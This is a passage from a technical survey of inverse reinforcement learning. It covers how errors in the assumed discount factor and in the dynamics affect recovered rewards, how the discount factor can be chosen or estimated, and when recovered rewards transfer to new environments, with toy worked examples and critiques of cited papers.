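These are all worst-case results, and a practical method doesn't choose Φ at random from all possible functions. Skalse and Abate consider what happens when the analyst knows more. By itself, a method's preference for some rewards over others can at best halve the largest possible error, by always picking a reward in the middle of the compatible set. Assumptions about the true reward alone don't help either, because every true reward has an indistinguishable alternative that is badly wrong at another discount factor. Restricting both the true and recovered rewards to the same limited set, the remedy mentioned earlier, is more promising, provided that the true reward is in the set.

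**A single rewarded transition** is the strongest form of sparsity, and Skalse and Abate give it as a case where their negative result no longer applies. In the three-state world, an analyst who allows a reward only for entering G recovers the right goal at any γ̂ above 0. They explain that the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, which is true when actions have deterministic outcomes but not in general. Suppose a risky path leads to M at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends the run, while a safe path always reaches M two steps later. At γ = 0.9 the safe path is better, by 0.81 to 0.6, and at γ = 0.5 the risky one is, by 0.6 to 0.25. An analyst who sees the safe choice and assumes γ̂ = 0.5 can explain it with one rewarded transition only by putting the reward somewhere on the safe path, and so again fails to recover the goal.

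A sparse reward also gives less protection against a wrong discount factor when there is more than one goal. If the demonstrator passes up a prize worth 1 now for a second prize five steps later, the second prize must be worth at least 1.7 if γ = 0.9, but at least 32 if γ = 0.5. An analyst who assumed the wrong γ would correctly identify both goals but badly misjudge how the demonstrator trades one off against the other.

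**Requiring the reward to depend only on the state** rules out most potentials, but the recovered reward can still be wrong. Fitting the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at γ̂ = 0.5, with rewards for arriving in each state and the reward for S set to 0, gives 0.04 for arriving in M and 0.28 for arriving in G. At γ0 = 0.9, staying in M forever is worth 0.4, which is more than the reward for arriving in G, so the planner stops one step short of the goal. This failure comes from the low γ̂, not from a deliberately bad choice of Φ. The low γ̂ forces the fit to reward arriving in M, and a state-only reward that does this also rewards staying there. In this example the failure occurs for any γ̂ below about 0.58, so the restriction protects against moderate errors in γ̂.

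Regularisation penalises large rewards, which keeps the potentials small and therefore the leftover term small. At γ̂ = 0.5, the reward with the smallest sum of squares that fits the same demonstrator gives 0.03 for moving from S to M, 0.05 for entering G, −0.06 for staying in S and −0.07 for staying in M. A planner using this reward with γ0 = 0.9 still goes straight to G. But the penalty has spread the reward over all four actions, and most of its magnitude is now negative reward for staying in place. Regularisation therefore makes planning in the original world safer but the goal harder to read. The advantage reward is the extreme case, with no leftover term at any discount factor but also nothing that identifies the goal.

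**Features or an anchor.** If the reward must be a weighted sum of features, shaping is possible only when the features can express γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a small set of features usually can't. An anchor action completely removes the freedom to choose Φ. The fit then gives a single reward, but that reward still depends on γ̂, as the table at the start of this section showed. With "stay" anchored at 0, underestimating γ0 doesn't harm planning in the corridor, because it adds only positive rewards for moving forward. Overestimating γ0 by just 0.05 can stop the planner from moving. At γ̂ = 0.95, the fit gives a reward of 2 for the goal and a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1 for each of the 20 steps before it. For a planner at the start using γ0 = 0.9, the discounted goal reward is 0.24 and the discounted penalties total 0.27, so it stays where it is.

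The corridor planner would have set out if it had planned with 0.95, the discount factor used in the fit. Using the same discount factor for both removes the leftover term, so anyone who stores a recovered reward should store its γ̂ too. Matching the discount factors is enough to copy the demonstrator in the original environment, where deliberately assuming a short horizon can even improve imitation. But it doesn't turn a reward for the steps along the way into a reward for the goal.

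## Choosing or estimating the discount factor

An analyst who doesn't know γ0 can look for the γ̂ that works best in practice, or try to learn γ0 from the log. A γ̂ that works well for imitation may be far from γ0.

### Why a short horizon might help

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that with few demonstrations an analyst should assume a γ̂ below γ0, even if γ0 is known. They consider someone who fits a reward to N logged state-action pairs and plans with it at γ̂, and they score the resulting policy with the true reward and γ0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the demonstrator is at most

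[2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] × √[log(|S||Π|/2δ)/2N] + R_max(γ0 − γ̂)/[(1 − γ0)(1 − γ̂)].

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ̂ for some reward. The first term is the error from having little data, which grows with γ̂. The second is the error from planning with the wrong horizon, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ0. The best γ̂ should therefore lie in between.

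The second term is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. With γ0 = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so this term alone allows a loss of 90 R_max, when no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. The first term loosens the bound further. With 100 states, 100 logged pairs and δ = 0.05, even in the most favourable case of |Π| = 1, the whole bound reaches its minimum of 99.3 R_max at γ̂ ≈ 0.26. Moving that minimum to γ̂ = 0.98 would take about 138,000 logged pairs. The bound therefore suggests which way to move γ̂, but an analyst can't use it to pick a value.

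The argument for the first term also has gaps. Xu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the size of Π, which they say is 1 at γ̂ = 0 and grows with γ̂. They define Π as the set of all policies that are optimal for some reward with a single best immediate action in each state. But they prove the γ̂ = 0 case by fixing one reward and showing that it has one optimal policy. If the reward can vary, the count is much larger. In the three-state world, an analyst can give the higher immediate reward to either action in S and to either action in M, so Π contains four policies at γ̂ = 0.

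The count doesn't depend on γ̂ when the reward can be any function of state and action. A reward of 0 for a policy's own actions and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor. The count also doesn't depend on γ̂ when rewards depend only on the state, at least for γ̂ above 0. Under such a reward, a policy is optimal when each of its actions leads to the highest expected next value V. For any V with this property, the reward V(s) − γ̂ × expected V(s′) produces V, whatever γ̂ is.

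A second problem is that the first term shrinks like 1/√N in the theorem but grows like √N in the appendix that derives it. The term is supposed to limit the error from actions that the estimated policy takes and the demonstrator never does. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the log never contains such an action, so this error is zero for any N, and the real difficulty is in the states that the log doesn't contain.

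A short horizon could still help there, because the fitted reward in an unlogged state is largely arbitrary and a short horizon limits its influence to choices made within a few steps of that state.

### Cross-validating γ̂

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of grid, each with nine actions per state, a 10 per cent chance of a random move and γ0 = 0.99.

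| Task | Grid | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of four random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of six random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of ten objects, depending on its outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 near the second colour only, 0 elsewhere |

They fitted the reward with a modified version of Ng and Russell's linear program and chose γ̂ by cross-validation, which means judging each candidate on data that played no part in the fit:

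1. Put 80 per cent of the logged state-action pairs in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Draw 20 values of γ̂ at random between 0 and γ0.
3. For each value, fit a reward to the training set and plan with it at the same γ̂.
4. Count the validation states in which the planned action differs from the demonstrator's, and keep the γ̂ with the fewest differences.

Xu and colleagues repeated this in ten random environments per task. The best γ̂ was below γ0 in all four tasks and at every data size. With limited data, the number of wrong actions usually fell as γ̂ rose from 0, reached a minimum and then climbed steeply. The best γ̂ was high when there was hardly any data, dropped as the log grew, and later rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that a long horizon is useful at first because it extends the few known actions to neighbouring states. Choosing γ̂ by cross-validation worked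 clearly better than using γ0, and almost as well as an oracle that trained on the whole log and checked its policy in every state.

These results show that a lower γ̂ can improve imitation, but the setting favoured it. On a 10 × 10 grid, no two cells are more than 18 moves apart, even without diagonal moves, so a demonstrator with a 100-step horizon behaves much like one with a shorter horizon. The modified linear program treats an undemonstrated state as if the run ended there, but the planner continues through it. This mismatch disappears at γ̂ = 0 and grows with γ̂, so it may cause some of the errors at high values. The program also used the true dynamics, which an offline analyst usually has to estimate.

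A second algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, gave a similar pattern with a true horizon of 20 steps. But Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations of matching length for each candidate horizon, which is impossible with a fixed log.

The search procedure also needs changes before anyone uses it on real data. Its upper limit is γ0, which the analyst may not know. Drawing γ̂ uniformly concentrates the search on very short horizons, because half of the range from 0 to 0.99 corresponds to horizons of about two steps or less. In about 44 per cent of such searches, none of the 20 candidates would have a horizon above 20 steps. A list of horizons such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps covers the range more evenly.

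Most importantly, Xu and colleagues measured success by agreement with the demonstrator's actions in the same environment and did not compare the recovered rewards with the true ones. Held-out data can't distinguish the four rewards fitted to the three-state world in the previous section, because each exactly reproduces the demonstrator's choice frequencies when the planner uses the matching γ̂.

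### Complications with a fixed log

Errors in estimated dynamics are another reason to shorten the horizon. Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, prove a bound in which these errors are multiplied by 2R_max γ̂/(1 − γ̂)². Lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes this multiplier 110 times smaller. However, like the bound of Xu and colleagues, theirs also includes a term that grows with the difference between the two discount factors.

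But when Ahn and colleagues lowered the discount factor in two existing imitation methods, DemoDICE and SMODICE, performance on the simulated hopper only got worse. Both methods are meant to match the demonstrator's discounted distribution of states and actions, in which a pair at step t has weight γᵗ. However, they estimate it with a classifier that weights every logged step equally. The discounted and equally weighted distributions are similar when γ = 0.99 and runs are long, but they differ at lower values of γ.

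The same mistake could ruin a reward fitted by the likelihood gradient. Every complete run in the three-state world contains one move from S to M and one arrival in G, so the demonstrator's undiscounted feature totals are both 1. But at γ̂ = 0.9, no policy can have a discounted total above 0.9 for entering G, because the earliest arrival is on the second step. An analyst who compared undiscounted totals from the log with discounted totals from the model would raise the weight on G forever.

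Discounting the log would remove the mismatch, but at a low γ it would put nearly all the weight on the first few steps of each run. Ahn and colleagues instead change where the simulated runs start. They draw starting states from all time steps, weighted so that the discounted visits are roughly even over time. This keeps weight on the later parts of the log and doesn't change which policy is best. An exact correction would draw starting states only from the single expert run, but that worked badly, so they draw from the whole dataset and accept an approximate match.

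With this correction, the method performed well at discount factors from 0.6 to 0.99. Lower values showed a benefit only with a smaller dataset of 40 expert and 80 random runs, where the best discount factor was below 0.99 for three of the four simulated robots (all except the half-cheetah). Each result is an average over only three random seeds and measures imitation.

Simulated runs must be kept short, which also limits the discount factor. *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jarboui and Perchet, 2021) puts the limits at 10 steps and a discount factor of about 0.9. Even at 0.9, the first 10 steps carry only 65 per cent of the total weight, and at 0.99 they carry less than 10 per cent.

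They kept γ = 0.99 for the whole task and trained a separate model on the log to predict which states the current policy would reach later. From those states they ran short simulations, five steps long in practice, and weighted the steps with a second discount factor of 0.9. The method therefore covers a long horizon without long simulations, but it also relies on the model that picks the starting points. When the extra data came only from a random policy, that model did worse, and a simpler imitation method narrowly beat theirs on two of the three robots.

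### Can the log reveal γ0?

If the reward can take any value for each state and action, every discount factor fits the log equally well, so choices alone can't identify it. Rust showed this for the economists' model in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar analysed it further in 2002. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does an anchor action, as the four fitted rewards showed.

The analyst therefore has to know how rewards are related across states or actions. Magnac and Thesmar proposed a restriction on a combination of immediate rewards and later values, which is hard to justify from outside knowledge. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, 2020) restricts only immediate rewards. It uses what economists call an exclusion restriction, assuming the analyst knows that two choices bring the same immediate reward but lead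 to different futures. If the demonstrator still prefers one of the choices, the preference must come from the difference in their futures, and its strength depends on γ0.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the three-state world prefers "go" to "stay" by 0.09 in S and by 0.1 in M. Suppose the analyst knows that moving from S to M and staying in S both have an immediate reward of 0. The fitted reward for the move is (0.09 − 0.1γ̂)/(1 − γ̂). Setting this to 0 gives γ̂ = 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which is the true value, and the fitted reward for entering G is then 1.

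But the estimates are sensitive to the restriction. If the move has a hidden penalty of 0.05, the preference in S falls to 0.085. The analyst then infers a discount factor of 0.85 and a reward of 0.67 for entering G, and cannot detect the mistake from the log. Even with a correct restriction, estimating γ0 in this example with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 90,000 visits to each state.

Abbring and Daljord also prove that an exclusion restriction generally leaves a finite set of discount factors, which may contain more than one value. For example, suppose shoppers each have a coupon valid for three days, ending on payday. They are soft-optimal with α = 1, and waiting has a reward of 0. Among shoppers who still have the coupon, 22 per cent redeem it on the first day, 19 per cent on the second and 88 per cent on the third. The analyst assumes that redeeming the coupon is worth the same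 on the first two days but may be worth more on payday.

The restriction gives a quadratic equation in γ̂ with two solutions, roughly 0.79 and 0.11. At 0.79, redeeming the coupon on an ordinary day is worth 0.23, and the shopper often waits because payday is better. At 0.11, the shopper gives payday little weight and often waits because they dislike using the coupon on an ordinary day, which is worth −1.22. Both explanations fit the three percentages exactly. An analyst who is sure that using a coupon isn't unpleasant can rule out the second, but that is another assumption from outside the log.

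An exclusion restriction is partly testable because, for some logs, no valid discount factor solves the equation. If the demonstrator in the three-state world preferred "go" more strongly in S than in M, the equation would require a discount factor above 1. The analyst would then know that the restriction or the behavioural model was wrong.

### Present bias and mixed horizons

People who discount hyperbolically have no constant γ0 to estimate. The same is true under a common model of present bias, which gives full weight to a reward now and weight bδᵗ to a reward t steps ahead, where b below 1 is an extra penalty on every delayed reward. With b = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, a person prefers 10 now to 14 on the next step, since 14 × 0.665 is about 9.3. If both rewards are one step further away, the same person prefers the 14, so they will plan to wait for it and then change their mind once the 10 is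 available immediately.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) extends the method to such people, assuming that they foresee these changes of mind. Exclusion restrictions then give a system of polynomial equations in b and δ, which usually has finitely many solutions. In practice, the two factors are hard to estimate precisely, because the restrictions don't capture reversals of preference well. A log of actions contains the decision to take 10 but not the earlier intention to wait for 14. The log would be more informative if it included chances to commit in advance, such as putting money in an account that blocks early withdrawals.

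A log may also combine trajectories from people with different planning horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan, Doshi-Velez and Engelhardt, 2024) studies demonstrators who share one reward but have different, unknown discount factors. The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations is larger when the analyst doesn't know these factors. The paper's two algorithms estimate the shared reward together with a discount factor for each demonstrator.

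Such variation can help if the analyst knows who produced which run. Suppose a second Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with the same β of 10, has a discount factor of 0.5 in the three-state world. This demonstrator prefers "go" by 0.25 in S and by 0.5 in M. With "stay" again anchored at 0, the four unknowns are the two rewards for moving forward and the two discount factors. The four observed preferences give four equations, whose only solution is the true one, with rewards of 0 and 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The assumption that both demonstrators share a reward serves as an exclusion restriction. If they actually wanted different things, some of that difference would appear in the estimates as a difference in patience.

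### A procedure for each aim

If the aim is to copy the demonstrator in the original environment, the analyst can treat γ̂ as a tuning parameter. Cross-validation is suitable for this, with a few changes to the version above:

1. Hold out whole runs instead of single steps, because the same or very similar states often occur close together in a run.
2. Try a spread of horizons, but leave out any that the learned simulator can't support.
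3. Fit and plan with the same γ̂, and check that the method discounts the logged runs and the simulated runs in the same way.
4. Score the held-out actions by their probability if the demonstrator's choices vary, and by the number of mismatches if they don't.

The selected discount factor is an estimate of what works with this log and method, not of γ0, and it may change when more data arrive.

Predictive accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing the discount factor if someone will use the reward to plan in another environment or to say what the demonstrator wanted. The analyst should first look for evidence about γ0 outside the log, such as the demonstrator's choices between known sums of money at different dates. If there is none, the analyst should use an exclusion restriction that a domain expert would defend, and report every discount factor that satisfies it.

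Without either, the analyst can fit the reward across the plausible range of γ̂ and keep only the conclusions that hold throughout. In the three-state world with "stay" anchored at 0, raising γ̂ from 0.85 to 0.95 changes the reward for entering G from 0.67 to 2 and the reward for moving to M from 0.03 to −0.1. Entering G has by far the largest reward across the range, so an analyst who trusts the anchor can report it as the main goal. The sign of the reward for moving to M depends on the assumed γ̂, so the analyst should leave open whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes that move.

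## When a recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics

When the two actions in the three-state world swap effects, "stay" moves the agent forward and "go" does nothing. A recovered reward can fail in this swapped world, as the cloned rule did. The advantage reward, which gives 0 for "go", −0.09 for "stay" in S and −0.1 for "stay" in M, fits the original log exactly. An analyst can store it as one number per state-action pair or one number per transition from a state to the next. The table gives the returns of three policies in the swapped world at γ = 0.9.

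| Behaviour after the swap | True reward | Advantage reward, stored by action | Advantage reward, stored by transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves S | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Moves to M and waits there | 0 | −0.09 | −0.9 |
| Goes to G | 0.9 | −0.18 | 0 |

When the reward is stored by action, the best policy ranks last, and an agent that plans with this reward presses "go" in S forever. Storing the reward by transition gives every policy its true return minus 0.9, so the agent goes to G.

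The two versions treat the potential of the next state differently. If the analyst computes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the state that actually follows, it cancels along every path, whatever the dynamics. A number stored for a state and an action can only contain the average of γΦ(s′) under the old dynamics. In a new environment this leaves an extra reward of

γ × [expected Φ(s′) under the old dynamics − expected Φ(s′) under the new dynamics],

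much like the leftover term from a wrong discount factor. "Go" in S used to lead to M, where Φ is 1, and now leads back to S, where Φ is 0.9. Each press therefore earns a spurious 0.09. Pressing forever earns 0.9, as much as the trip to G is worth.

Storing rewards by transition works here because the swap only relabels the buttons, so every transition under the new dynamics also existed under the old ones. It can fail when the new dynamics add transitions or change the probabilities of an action's outcomes, because the log constrains only each action's expected reward under the old dynamics.

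The leftover term can also appear when the environment stays the same but the analyst's model of it is wrong. Suppose "stay" in S leads to M 1 per cent of the time in the model, but never in reality. For some rewards that fit the log under this model, Φ(M) exceeds Φ(S) by more than 10. A planner that uses one of these rewards in the real environment never leaves S. As with a wrong discount factor, arbitrarily small errors can cause this failure. Planning with the same faulty model avoids the leftover term, but the model can still cause other mistakes. Skalse and Abate mention a 2021 algorithm by Viano and colleagues designed to make IRL more robust to wrong dynamics.

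### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues tried to separate the reward from the dynamics in 2018 with adversarial IRL. The method alternates between training a classifier, which estimates whether a transition came from the demonstrator or from the current policy, and changing the policy so that its transitions look more like the demonstrator's. As Kang sets it out, the classifier's probability that a transition came from the demonstrator has a special form:

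D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)],  f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the current policy, and g is meant to become the reward and h the potential. The policy's reward for a transition is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The policy therefore maximises the total of f plus an entropy bonus with α = 1.

At an exact equilibrium, the policy behaves like the demonstrator and the classifier must output D = 1/2. That requires f = log π(a | s), which is the advantage for a soft-optimal demonstrator. Kang points out that an ordinary classifier fitted to the logged actions estimates the same quantity, so adversarial training adds no information. Adversarial training also requires new runs of each intermediate policy, which must come from a simulator in the offline setting. In a deterministic world, an offline analyst could skip adversarial training, estimate log π from the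 logged data and solve for g and h directly.

Either way, the result is useful only if there is one way to split f into g and h. Fu and colleagues claimed that this holds when g depends only on the state. They called the resulting reward "disentangled", meaning that it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics considered. Kang proves a version of the claim in which g equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof requires four conditions, and Kang shows that the ambiguity can return if any one of them fails.

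For the guarantee to hold, the true reward must depend only on the state, and the analyst must restrict g in the same way. If g can also depend on the action, any h can fit the demonstrations, because g can absorb the difference. With h = 0, for example, g is log π, which rewards the demonstrator's habits, so an agent trained on it keeps pressing "go" after the swap.

The dynamics must be deterministic. The advantage depends on the state and action, but f also depends on the next state, so the two usually can't be equal when the next state is random. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) removed this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its average under a learned model. Kang shows that the reward may still be ambiguous. Suppose a state has two actions, one that always leads to B and one that leads to A or C with equal probability. Adding 1 to the potential of A and subtracting 1 from that of C leaves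 the average potential after each action unchanged, so behaviour in that state doesn't reveal the change. Recovery then requires dynamics under which only a constant potential has the same average for every action.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of these links must also connect every pair of states. Every state must have a predecessor and a successor. The three-state world meets these conditions if the run continues in G instead of ending there, since S can lead to S or M, which links S and M, and M can lead to M or G, which links M and G.

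A chessboard fails this test if a piece must move to an adjacent square every turn. Every move takes the piece to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 0.9 from that of every black one changes the discounted return by exactly 1 for any walk that starts on white and 0 for any that starts on black. The change depends only on the starting square, so it never affects behaviour. But if the piece is then allowed to wait, staying on a white square forever earns an extra 10, and the planner may well give up the goal for it.

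Finally, training has to reach the exact equilibrium, and the classifier has to be flexible enough to represent it. If training stops early, f partly describes the unfinished policy. Even when all four conditions hold, the unknown constant is harmless only if the agent can't change the length of the run. In the first section, such a constant led to a wrong decision once an exit was added to S.

### A rank condition that is too weak

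Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the connectivity condition too restrictive and hard to verify, and replace it with a condition on the rank of a matrix.

Their argument starts from the difference b(s) between the recovered and true state-only rewards. If both rewards explain the behaviour, there is a function F of the state with

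b(s) = γ × expected F(s′) − F(s)

for every action. Zhang and colleagues average this over the demonstrator's actions and write it as (γP − I)F = b, where P is the table of average transition probabilities. They then let γ approach 1 and argue that if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, F must be constant, and b with it.

The rank condition implies that F is constant when b is zero, but b is the unknown error that the proof has to rule out. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so the averaged equation has a solution F for every b. Averaging discards the useful constraint that each action must separately give the same b(s). Kang's proof keeps this constraint by comparing the actions one by one.

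The chessboard is a counterexample to the rank condition. If the demonstrator can get from any square to any other, P − I has rank |S| − 1, yet the alternating reward remains, even in the limit as γ approaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the rank condition holds with high probability in large random environments. They draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all sets of next-state probabilities as equally likely. All but one of the singular values of P − I are then close to 1, and the remaining one is 0. They infer that poor transfer in practice comes from the choice of learning algorithm. That may be true in some cases, but their result doesn't establish it. In their random environments almost any state can follow any other, whereas a robot or a piece in a maze can reach only a few states in one step. The rank condition also doesn't guarantee transfer,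 even where it holds.

### Demonstrations under two dynamics

Demonstrations in two environments can identify the reward even if it depends on the action. Each environment permits its own shaping terms, and a wrong reward survives only if it differs from the true one by a term that both permit. Rolland and colleagues gave the exact condition in 2022, for endless runs:

rank [ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1.

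The matrices P⁰ and P¹ contain the next-state probabilities for every state and action in the two environments, and the matrix E copies each state's potential to all of its actions. The columns of E − γP⁰ span the shaping terms for the first environment, and those of E − γP¹ span them for the second. Each span has dimension |S|. Both contain the constant rewards, so the rank of the combined matrix [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] is at most 2|S| − 1. If the spans share nothing else, the rank reaches this maximum and the analyst knows the reward up to a constant.

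The condition assumes that both demonstrators are soft-optimal for the same reward on states and actions, and that the analyst knows their policies exactly. The first assumption is easy to violate by accident. A prize for entering G is attached to "go" in M in the original world but to "stay" in M in the swapped world, so the two demonstrators have different rewards on states and actions. An analyst who pooled the two logs would have to express the prize as a reward for being in G.

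*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition isn't enough when the analyst has only a finite log. Its example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above 0.

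With β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the demonstrator chooses that action with probability 0.498. A demonstrator with the opposite goal would choose it with probability 0.502, and telling the two apart would take roughly 50,000 visits to the bad state. Suppose the analyst infers the wrong goal and uses the resulting reward in a third environment, where the agent can stay in the good state or leave it, and always returns after one step in the bad state. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected true return, excluding entropy bonuses, is 5, while the best possible is 9.5.

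### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much a second environment helps by using the principal angles between the spaces of shaping terms that the two environments permit. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The next one, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and in the example it is small when β is small. Each log confines the true reward to a band around the estimate. When θ₂ is small, the two bands are nearly parallel and overlap in a long strip, so the estimate can fit both logs and still be far from the true reward.

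Suppose each demonstrator comes within ε̂ of the best possible return under the recovered reward, counting entropy bonuses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from using this reward under any dynamics whatever is then at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ describe how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large.

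The theorem requires that the demonstrator's policy give every action some probability, as a soft-optimal one does, and that every policy visit every state with some minimum frequency. The three-state world fails the second requirement, since an agent that starts in S and stays there never visits M. The constants are also very large. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with two actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the bound contains the factors 2¹² and e²⁰, which multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a worst case. The result is therefore a reason to prefer dissimilar environments, but an analyst can't use it to determine how much data is enough.

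One experiment in a windy grid world recovered a reward from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and in still air with the actions relabelled. Stronger winds made θ₂ larger, and the reward transferred better, as the theorem predicts.

With a single demonstrator and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer is impossible even to all dynamics close to the original ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had shown this in 2023. Their later paper gives an approximate guarantee under the same assumptions as for two demonstrators. The loss in a new environment is at most the larger of 4ε̂/(ησ) and

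2D² sin²(θ_max)/η,

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration and θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but leave the term with θ_max unchanged. A small change in the dynamics keeps θ_max small, but their bound on its sine multiplies the size of the change by γ/(1 − γ), among other factors. At γ = 0.99 that is 99, so with a long horizon the guarantee covers only very slight changes.

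Under the two theorems, demonstrations should come from environments that differ as much as possible, while a reward recovered from a single environment is safe to use only in environments that closely resemble it.

### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If someone can still choose where to record the demonstrator, it makes sense to pick the environments that reveal the most about the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a procedure for choosing from a finite list of dynamics. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and that runs have a fixed length.

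They measure the information in an environment by how strongly a small change in the weights would change the soft-optimal behaviour there. A change that has no effect on behaviour can't be detected in that environment, however many runs the analyst collects. The procedure has two phases:

1. Visit the available environments in turn until the estimated weights are roughly right.
2. From then on, ask for demonstrations in the environment with the most information about whatever the earlier runs left uncertain, and refit the reward after each batch.

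After a long enough first phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks inversely with the total number of runs, up to logarithmic factors. This holds if each batch is not too large and the first phase uses at most half the budget. The number of available environments affects only the length of the first phase. For any other environment, the bound has an additional term for any combination of weights that matters there but that no available environment reveals, and more data from the available environments cannot reduce this term.

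The required length of the first phase depends on the unknown reward, so it can't be calculated in advance. Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget, but skipping it worked better in their tests. In one test, they generated ten random environments, some much more alike than others, and collected 100 runs. The worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 without the first phase, 0.136 with it, 0.196 when they visited the environments in turn throughout, and 0.244 when all the runs came from one environment. When all ten environments differed from each other about equally, choosing among them instead of taking turns only reduced the loss from 0.032 to 0.029.

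In a test with 100 random mazes, the procedure often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the demonstrator wandered at random in them, which showed that no reachable square was better than another.

The procedure uses earlier demonstrations to choose each environment, so it is not offline. Villin and colleagues also describe a variant that selects all the environments in advance. It sets the weights to zero, so that the assumed demonstrator acts at random, and uses only the dynamics to calculate the information in each environment. This variant is useful only before the log is collected.

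Part of the calculation is still useful with an existing log. The true weights do not affect which combinations of weights an environment can reveal. An analyst who knows the dynamics behind each log can therefore check, before planning, whether a new environment depends on a combination that none of the logs could have revealed.

### Choosing one reward when nothing narrows the set

The analyst often has one log, no trustworthy anchor and no reason to think that the reward depends only on the state. They must then pick from the feasible set, whose rewards lead to different behaviour in the new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups existing methods by how they choose. Some use an arbitrary feasible reward, with no assurance that it is the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest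 worst-case regret, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. A third group minimises the average regret over the feasible rewards.

The return of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward, so its average return over a set of rewards equals its return under the average reward, or centroid. Maximizing the average return therefore requires solving only one planning problem.

The feasible set is unbounded, so averaging over it also requires choosing how to weight the rewards. A common choice is to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before any demonstrations are seen. In the three-state world with a reward for each state and action, 36 per cent of these rewards make it optimal to move to M and wait there, but only 14 per cent make it optimal to stay put in both states. Lazzati and Metelli construct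 weightings without this bias for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators. They also derive formulas for the centroids and an algorithm that estimates them from a fixed log, with a guarantee on its efficiency.

That guarantee concerns the centroid, not the demonstrator's reward. If rewards between −1 and 1 are weighted equally, the average of all the rewards that make "go" optimal in both states is 0.03 for "go" in S, 0.06 for "go" in M and about −0.5 for "stay" in either. After the swap, an agent that plans with this average presses "go" in S forever. Its true return is 0 whether the demonstrator wanted to enter G or, implausibly, to press "go" in M. An unbiased weighting would change the numbers, but it would still average over rewards that fit the log equally well. The centroid is a reasonable choice for someone who has to act without more evidence, but it doesn't recover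 the goal.

### A known target environment

Unlike the centroid, a correct anchor identifies the reward for each state and action that the log covers. If the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state and action, the recovered reward therefore transfers to any dynamics that keep the agent within those states. Estimation error remains, but an analyst can reduce it by taking the target environment into account while fitting the reward.

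*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with two logs, neither of which includes rewards. One comes from a soft-optimal demonstrator in the source environment, and the other contains transitions from the target environment that anyone may have produced. The environments share states, actions and a reward, but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The analyst knows the discount factors and temperatures. The analyst also knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy, a condition that generalises the anchor.

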